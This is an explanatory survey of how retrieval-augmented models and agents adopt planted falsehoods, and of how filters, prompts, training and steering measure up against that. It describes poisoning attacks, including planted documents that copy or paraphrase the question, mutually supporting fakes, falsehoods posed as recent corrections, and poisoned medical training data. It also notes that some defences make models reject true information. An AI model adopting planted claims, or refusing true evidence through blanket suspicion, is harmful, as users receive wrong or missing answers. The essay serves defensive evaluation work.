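Developers can change how much weight a model gives to the pages it reads, though they can't stop people from publishing false ones. A model that always kept to its own knowledge would never adopt a planted falsehood, but documents couldn't correct its mistakes or add information about events after its training cutoff. Under the odds rule, giving every page less weight reduces the influence of true claims as much as false ones. A countermeasure can avoid this loss of true information only if it helps the model distinguish true claims from false ones.

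The probability method in *ClashEval* made models reject more false passages, but also more true ones. Claude avoided invented OpenClaw add-ons, but it also rejected the genuine product. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted 85.32% of valid corrections to its answers on exam questions, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74%. The paper suggests that GPT-4o relies too heavily on its own knowledge. But Llama-3.1-8B may accept almost any correction, valid or not, so these figures mean little without the rates at which both models accepted false corrections.

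### Measuring both sides

A fair test asks the same questions with false text and with true text, and repeats both runs with the countermeasure switched on. Suppose the countermeasure lowers adoption of false text by *a* percentage points and lowers accuracy with true text by *c* points. If a share *f* of searches return only false answers, it reduces the total number of errors when

f > c/(a + c)

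This assumes that every avoided adoption becomes a correct answer, which favours the countermeasure.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared the answers to each question with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. On one set of 100 questions with a single planted passage, a filter called TrustRAG appeared to remove the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduce it into 20 others. After reading these 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the removals and 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the new response mentioned the false answer but doubted or rejected it.

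When the model was told to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of responses endorsing the false answer rose from 35% to 61% on that set and from 42% to 55% on another, according to a grading model. The main model in these tests was Llama-3-8B, so a larger model might respond differently.

Ratings can also measure both the adoption of false information and the refusal of true information. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a language model rated claims from 1 to 7, and the researchers subtracted its average rating of false claims from its average rating of true ones. General suspicion lowers both averages and leaves the gap unchanged. Briefing the model on common misinformation strategies widened this gap most for claims it said it had no factual basis for judging. In an experiment with 749 American adults, the briefing also helped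 most with unfamiliar claims. Knowing common misinformation strategies can therefore partly make up for not knowing the facts.

### Instructions to check

Adoption fell most, from 100% to about zero on five challenges, when Park and colleagues told their security agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they couldn't. The agents marked the planted claims, such as the one about SQLite, as unverified and returned to a plan based on the source code.

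The prompt worked because the agents had source code to check claims against. Without such evidence, the prompt could make an agent more careful but couldn't give it the right answer. Park and colleagues report results only for false claims. A true write-up also contains claims about outside software that an agent can't check, and the prompt might lead the agent to disregard those too.

Having the agent compare several write-ups reduced adoption substantially when a correct one existed, but failed when none did. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that rephrased each question about ten ways to find pages that an attacker had not altered. The system kept its original answer if more than five retrieved passages contained it. Otherwise, it took a vote among the answers to the rephrased questions,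 counting only answers that also appeared in more than five passages. This raised accuracy by up to 19.4 points, but Weller and colleagues expected it, too, to work less well for subjects with little coverage. For Tarnbrook Valves, counting passages would favour whoever repeated a claim most often.

Park and colleagues think the strongest practical defence is to restrict an agent to established sources. The agent loses little true information this way about an old vulnerability, such as the one in Log4j, but the restriction can exclude the only information available about a new one.

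Yang and colleagues measured how three prompts affected both the adoption of false information and the refusal of true information, and averaged the results over six models. The "compare" prompt told the model to check tool results against its own knowledge and the limits of the task, "verify" told it to use tools again to investigate conflicts, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts and explain its answer.

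| Tool and measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: adoption of false results | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Search: accuracy with true results | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Second model: adoption of false results | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Second model: accuracy with true results | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Code: adoption of false results | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
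| Code: accuracy with true results | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For search, the "compare" prompt reduced adoption by 7.8 points and accuracy by 3.3 points. By the formula above, it would reduce errors only if at least 30% of searches returned nothing but false answers, which is far more than most users are likely to see. The "verify" prompt reduced adoption by 5.4 points with no measured loss of accuracy. Its effect on search may be small because the researchers also removed the true answer from any further search results. With the code tool, where a model can redo the calculation itself, "verify" reduced adoption by 9.8 points.

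### Labels, further training and steering

Yang and colleagues also attached labels to false search results and told the models to take them into account. Average adoption was 70.3% with a "low reliability" label and 74.9% with a "high reliability" one, compared with 75.4% with no label or instruction. Naming the source made little difference: average adoption ranged from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. Even when the label put a result's reliability at 0.10, the models adopted it 71.5% of the time.

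The main findings on labels cover only false search results, so they don't show how often a "low" label would make a model reject a true search result. A search provider would also need a way to tell which pages to label "low".

Further training helped little. The most consistent method was direct preference optimization, which shows a model two responses to the same false result and trains it to prefer the one that doesn't adopt the false answer. This reduced adoption by 4.7 percentage points in Qwen3-30B, 1.4 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.1 in Gemma-4-31B, but it also reduced accuracy with true results by 1.7, 0.7 and 0.3 points respectively. The training would therefore reduce total errors only if more than about 21% to 33% of searches, depending on the model, returned nothing but false answers.

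Training on examples of successful resistance reduced accuracy in all three models and increased adoption in two. In GPT-OSS-20B, adoption rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 85.6%. Rewarding correct answers, whether the results were true or false, largely preserved accuracy but reduced adoption only in Qwen3-30B. These methods may have performed poorly partly because the training material included sets with four true results for each false one, whereas the test offered no true results.

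Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Yang and colleagues averaged the activity after false code outputs, subtracted the average after true ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity as it worked on new problems. At a low strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false outputs and answered more problems correctly, and it lost no accuracy when the outputs were true. The other two models also adopted fewer false outputs but had no similar gain in correct answers, so they mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even when the outputs were true.

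### Filtering documents before the model reads them

A retrieval system can also remove suspicious documents before they reach the model. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters for the 50 documents that a search returns:

1. A second encoder turns each document into a new vector. The program sorts the vectors into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. The program compares the words of the question, A, with the first 20 tokens of each document, B. It discards the document if the overlap |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, or a similar measure for short phrases, exceeds 0.8. This catches planted texts that open with a copy of the question.
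3. A language model answers the question from memory and compares its answer with each document's claim. It discards a document that strongly contradicts it, unless there is evidence of a genuine update. If the model is unsure, it keeps the document.

The third filter is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree. The main test used 100 questions from each of three sets, with five planted documents per question.

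| Question set | Attack success: no filter | Attack success: TRIS | Correct: no attack | Correct: attack, no filter | Correct: attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, accuracy remained 16 points below its level without an attack. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the third filter discarding genuine documents. Some of the shortfall must also come from the attacks that still succeeded. Running the filters on unpoisoned documents would separate the two causes, but the main results don't include such a run.

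The second filter provided most of the protection on Natural Questions, cutting attack success from 67% to 4% on its own. An attacker can evade it by paraphrasing the question, which barely lowers the planted documents' ranking. Such attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the first two filters, compared with 45% with no filter. Running the third filter on every question reduced the rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

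The third filter works only where the model already knows the answer. On ten questions about events after the training cutoff, it kept all 50 genuine documents but offered no protection. Its exception for updates could also let through attacks like *ToxicRAG*, which present a falsehood as recent news. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test such attacks, or attackers who know the second encoder or the filters' thresholds.

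Other filters have also worked much better against attackers who did not try to evade them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cut the success rate of a standard attack from 79% to 1%. After two simple changes to the format of the planted documents, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. *CleanBase* (2026) missed 20% of planted documents when a language model had paraphrased them, and 96% when the attacker knew the details of the filter. However, these evasive documents were usually less effective even with no defence. *ShieldRAG* (2026) held up better on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B. With five planted documents from a mixture of attacks, its accuracy fell to 77% and the attacks succeeded 5% of the time. Its accuracy against any single attack was 85% to 87%.

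### Keeping retrieved text away from the writer

Models sometimes notice a false claim and pass it on anyway. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, respond by preventing the model that writes the answer from reading the retrieved documents. Four components share the work:

1. The Extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims, each with its source. This removes most of the persuasive wording.
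2. The Auditor gives each claim a risk score and rejects it if the score exceeds 0.65.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes an answer from the approved claims alone.

The risk score is

R = I(1 − S)

where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the Auditor rejects it. If half of the other claims agree, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes.

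Across five question sets, attack success fell from 27.5% to 2.1%, but the system answered only 60% of questions when nobody had planted false information. It was right on about 82% of those, so it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for an ordinary retrieval system. The refusals therefore mostly replaced wrong answers. However, the score does not distinguish a lone falsehood from a lone truth, so if only one newspaper reported that Tarnbrook was solvent, the Auditor could reject that report too.

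The same formula explains the main weakness, which is planted documents that support one another. These got false claims through in 63.3% of cases. In another attack, five planted documents presented the falsehood as a correction of earlier research. Even after Yu and colleagues added a check against the model's own knowledge, this attack succeeded on 26% of questions about scientific claims, compared with 62% in an undefended system. The 2.1% figure is also uncertain, because each set had only about 50 questions and success on the scientific claims varied from 2.0% to 26.5% between samples.

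### False facts already in the weights

Filters on retrieved text can't remove a falsehood that a model learned in training. Alber and colleagues, who poisoned medical models, instead use an algorithm to compare the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as terms joined by relationships, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Poisoned training data doesn't alter the graph, so the check still works when the model can no longer distinguish the false claim from a true one.

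According to Hackster's *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, the check could catch around 90% of harmful content. Its usefulness also depends on how often it flags true statements. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch 63 of them. If it also flagged 10% of the other 930, then 93 of its 156 warnings would be false alarms. The graph also has to be up to date. If the check rejects every relationship missing from the graph, it will reject new medical findings, but if it accepts missing relationships, it will also accept new falsehoods.

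Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind limited a different kind of damage, in which a surprising new fact changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. Adding intermediate ideas to the text that stated the fact worked better than rewording the text or spelling out its logical consequences.

Their second method changes the training itself. The program calculates how much each weight should change, discards the largest 8% of the changes and applies the rest. In PaLM 2, the spread to unrelated answers fell by a median of 96%. The model still largely memorised the new text, and its predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text did not get worse. The results were similar in Gemma and Llama. The researchers found the method by accident and can't yet explain it.

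Neither method depends on whether the new fact is true, so neither makes a model refuse true information or stops it from learning a planted claim. A model trained this way might stop describing sand as vermilion, but it would still say that Tarnbrook had gone bankrupt.

### Text that is true but one-sided

Every method so far that tries to reject planted text looks for something false, contradictory or unusual in it. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted documents that made true claims but argued only one side of a contested issue. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after resolving their disagreements, judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252, so a fact-checker would have had no reason to remove any of them.

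The researchers asked 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When planted documents made up an average of 6.4% of the documents arguing either side of a topic, the average score was +0.115 if the planted documents supported the proposal and −0.129 if they opposed it. At 18.9%, the averages were +0.373 and −0.325.

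Their countermeasure classifies the top 20 documents by stance, then gives the model two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. If a side has too few, it searches as far as the fiftieth result. They also prompt the model to weigh the best evidence on both sides. The table shows the average scores at the highest dose.

| Side taken by planted documents | No countermeasure | Prompt only | Balanced documents only | Both |
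|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the reduction in bias came from balancing the documents, because a prompt can't supply arguments that the model never receives. Choosing documents for varied content let in fewer planted documents, but left a stronger bias when the planted documents opposed the proposal (−0.148, against +0.038 for balancing alone), since several different arguments can all favour one side. But an average near zero doesn't mean that each answer was balanced, because answers leaning in opposite directions cancel out.

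Yang, Dong and colleagues also tested the method with nothing planted. On a five-point scale, a grading model's average rating for coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51, while its rating for accuracy hardly changed (4.79 and 4.76). The method therefore did little measurable harm on contested questions. It could do harm on a factual question, because it reserves places for both sides regardless of the evidence. If a supplier asked whether Tarnbrook had gone bankrupt, the program would look for two pages saying that it had.
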